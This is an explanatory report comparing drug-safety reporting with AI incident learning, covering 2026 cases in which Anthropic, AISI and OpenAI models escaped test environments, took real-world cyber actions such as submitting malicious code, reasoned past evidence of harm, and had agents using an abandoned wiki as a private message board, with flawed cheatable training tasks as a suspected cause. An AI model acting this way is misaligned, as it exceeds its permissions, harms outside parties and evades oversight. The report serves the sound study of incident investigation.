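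In May 2016, less than three years after approving the drug, the FDA approved a new name for it, Trintellix. The manufacturers also had to agree to the change and pay for it.

Of the four cases, this one best supports collecting near misses. A few dozen reports, none involving a known injury, led to a fix that removed the cause of the errors instead of asking people to be careful. If the FDA had accepted only reports of serious harm, as most AI laws do, it would have had no reason to act until a patient bled or had a heart attack.

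The reports also needed very little investigation, because the similarity between the two names explained the mix-ups and the obvious fix was to change one of them. Whether the change worked is less certain. Nobody seems to have published a count of mix-ups between Trintellix and Brilinta to compare with the original 50, and a new name can always turn out to resemble that of a third drug. Mix-ups between the two drugs probably became less common, but that is a judgement based on the names, not a measurement.

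### Japan warns twice about the same names

Norvasc treats high blood pressure and angina, while Nolvadex treats breast cancer. The two names begin with the same three characters in Japanese script, so a pharmacist who types the start of one will see both, much as typing "tra" brings up tramadol and trazodone.

Manufacturers searched the public collection of pharmacy reports run by the Japan Council for Quality Health Care (日本医療機能評価機構) and issued warnings about mix-ups between Norvasc and Nolvadex, and between Theo-Dur, an asthma drug, and Tegretol, an epilepsy drug. In its talks abroad, the council describes such warnings as an example of voluntary safety work by Japanese companies. In July 2018 pharmacists received a second warning about Norvasc and Nolvadex, which again cited cases from the council's collection.

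The council doesn't say how many reports prompted either warning, or whether mix-ups became rarer. The second warning suggests that the first hadn't ended them. Both companies could have asked for a new name, as the makers of Brintellix did, but renaming is much more disruptive for an established drug. Norvasc had been on sale since 1993, and every pharmacist and patient who knew the old name would have had to learn a new one.

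The causes that pharmacies report may also steer people towards weak fixes. In the second half of 2018, pharmacies sent the council 18,062 reports about dispensing. They ticked "neglected to check" as a cause 15,826 times but named the medicine itself as a cause only 2,958 times. A manager who reads "neglected to check" will probably tell staff to check, but a manufacturer can act only if the pharmacy reports that the medicines' names look alike.

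### Capital letters and mixed evidence

The capitals in traMADol and traZODone are meant to draw attention to the letters that differ. The FDA and ISMP have promoted this inexpensive method since the early 2000s. In some laboratory tests, people told similar names apart more accurately when part of each name was capitalized, especially if they knew what the capitals were for.

Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Zhong and colleagues searched nine years of drug records from 42 American children's hospitals for signs that staff had confused any of 12 pairs of drug names. The rate of likely mix-ups didn't fall significantly after 2007, when hospitals were supposed to have started using capital letters to distinguish such names. The researchers didn't know exactly when each hospital had made the change, and the records don't show mistakes that pharmacists caught and corrected. The study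 could therefore have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The result is roughly what you would expect from ISMP's ranking, since capitals are a kind of reminder. Using them does little harm unless a pharmacy decides they have solved the problem and leaves the three-letter search unchanged.

### Too many reports, too few investigations

None of these fixes needed thousands of reports. Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian doctor who studies patient safety, and Carl Macrae, a British researcher on safety in organisations, think healthcare has drawn the wrong lesson from aviation, which uses a report mainly as a reason to investigate. In their view, hospitals collect far too many reports and investigate far too few. Managers treat a rising number of reports as a success in itself. Staff then spend their time filing and sorting accounts of familiar minor events, which leaves no time to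 find out why the important ones happened.

Japan's council closely fits the critics' description, because it received so many reports that it had to publish its statistics without analysis. Research inside hospitals also supports the critics. Kodate, Taneda and colleagues (2022), in *How do healthcare practitioners use incident data to improve patient safety*, interviewed 61 staff at two hospitals near Tokyo and observed 37 meetings that reviewed incidents. They noted whether anyone explored possible causes, questioned the proposed solution or asked what had been done about similar cases. Those present mostly exchanged practical information and gave little thought to weaknesses in the system.

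Defenders of large collections can reply that nobody knows in advance which 50 reports will matter. The people who reported confusion over Brintellix each described a small mistake that somebody had caught, and a stricter system would reject such reports. Some problems need no deep investigation, only enough reports to convince a regulator that they are real. Reporting may also do some good locally even if nobody analyses the reports. Most of the staff Kodate and colleagues interviewed thought reporting had made care safer, although the hospitals' safety managers had helped choose the interviewees.

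The reply justifies accepting a wide range of reports, but not treating them all equally. It also doesn't address the more awkward finding from those 37 meetings. The two hospitals already held regular reviews, so shifting money from collecting reports to discussing them would have changed little. They needed people who knew how to look for causes and could get software, packaging or staffing changed when they found one.

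### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Recordings gave AI developers in 2026 a large advantage over those hospitals. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had broken out of a test environment. The news prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Nine days later it disclosed three break-ins by its models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

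In one of the clearest examples in AI, a company's report led a competitor to find its own failures within days. ISMP's bulletins are meant to do the same for pharmacies.

The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises without the safeguards used in the public versions. They had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant files, and staff discovered a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with software that picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

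No hospital could review its work on that scale, but people made the search that mattered because an outsider was about to read the files.

The explanation changed as well. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures and believed the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and compared what the models did with the reasons they gave. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The change illustrates Macrae and Shojania's point, since anyone who had filed the July account without investigating further would have recorded the wrong cause.

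Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, had contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then behaved far worse than before. This shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused these four incidents.

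The same account describes a problem familiar to pharmacists. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The British institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two.

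In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss in the strict sense. The last defence was an alert person, and AISI acknowledged that the margin had been narrow in several cases for that reason.

Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, to see what the models could do in realistic conditions. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In James Reason's terms, this was a latent condition. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, which gave models reason to think no legitimate solution existed.

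AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they run, and review how it designs them. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its work.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) continued the investigation by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree, so fixing one company's model would leave the wider problem in place.

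AISI could change its own tests immediately, but it has no such control over developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers and hopes instead to help establish good practice. AISI is therefore in roughly the same position as ISMP, but with better access to the evidence.

### OpenAI and the abandoned wiki

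OpenAI's published cases include one that outsiders uncovered. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programmers' wiki that hardly anyone had edited for ten years. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki as their own message board for roughly two months.

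The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. After the breach at Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress had already asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer.

The promise may well have had an effect, since OpenAI went on to disclose more cases in October. But the framework only changes what OpenAI tells people, so more published cases would be a good result for the framework even though the agents' behavior might not have changed. A better test of the framework would be whether outsiders keep finding serious episodes that OpenAI knew about and left out.

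### Where the AI fixes rank

The table places the main changes on ISMP's scale. Some don't fit it well, especially training, because a nurse can forget a lesson, whereas training a model alters the model itself and every copy of it.

| Change | Nearest kind of fix | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic closes off the internet by default and checks this before each test | Constraint | Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented its four incidents |
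| AISI requires a reason for each grant of internet access | Rule that leads to a constraint | AISI has reported that the new controls are in place |
| Anthropic monitors tests live and blocks dangerous actions | Automation | The monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents |
| Anthropic reviews the models' reasoning afterwards | Automation | The review would have missed the most serious of the three main incidents |
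| Anthropic states the limits of a test as instructions | Rule | One model attacked much less often when it saw signs that it had no permission; Mythos 5 needed unmistakable evidence that the target was real |
| Anthropic revises its training | Education | In a simulated replay, two newer models did serious harm about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI adopts a framework for disclosure | Rule | OpenAI has published more cases |

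The first row is the AI equivalent of removing potassium chloride from the ward, and it is probably the most valuable change in the table. It can still fail, because Anthropic's partner meant its environment to be closed but left it open, and OpenAI's models broke out of one that was closed. A capable model may look for another way to the internet, whereas a nurse can't use a vial that isn't there. AISI (2026) rightly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

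The replay figures come closer than anything else in these cases to a measured fall in errors, but Anthropic is wary of them. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how they would act outside one. Anthropic has some evidence that extra training on good behaviour reduces biased reasoning, but the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the fall from 80% to 30% doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

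Even so, Anthropic tested its fixes against the original failures within weeks and published a result that reflected poorly on one of its own monitors. Nobody can recreate a medication error with the same nurse, corridor and vials to see what happens, but developers can come close to doing so with a model, and AISI has shown that an outside body can too. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

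### Has a public database led to a fix?

There is no well-documented case in which an entry in a public AI database caused a developer or deployer to fix something. Richards and colleagues come closest to a systematic search. Of the 4,743 news reports in their copy of the AI Incident Database, editors had marked 163 as responses, but only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. The companies in those five said they intended to learn from the event, but none said what it had learned or what it would do differently.

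Some entries do record a change. Police in Detroit changed how they used face recognition in response to three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The database holds a report of the new practice, but the police would have made the change without it. In another case, independent researchers found that a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, and a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

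Recent records still often lack the detail that Wei and Heim found missing. The AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) mentions wider internal investigations but no specific cause or fix. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and notes that public accounts often give very little information. Sidhu and colleagues argue generally that collecting incidents doesn't produce learning by itself.

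An engineer may have read an entry and changed a product without saying so. The Japanese drug warnings were weak, but they cited the reports that had prompted them, so anyone could trace the connection. AI developers do not usually cite the reports that lead them to change a product.

Carl Macrae studied the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and identified 24 separate sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. Richards and colleagues explain that he could do this because official accident investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.
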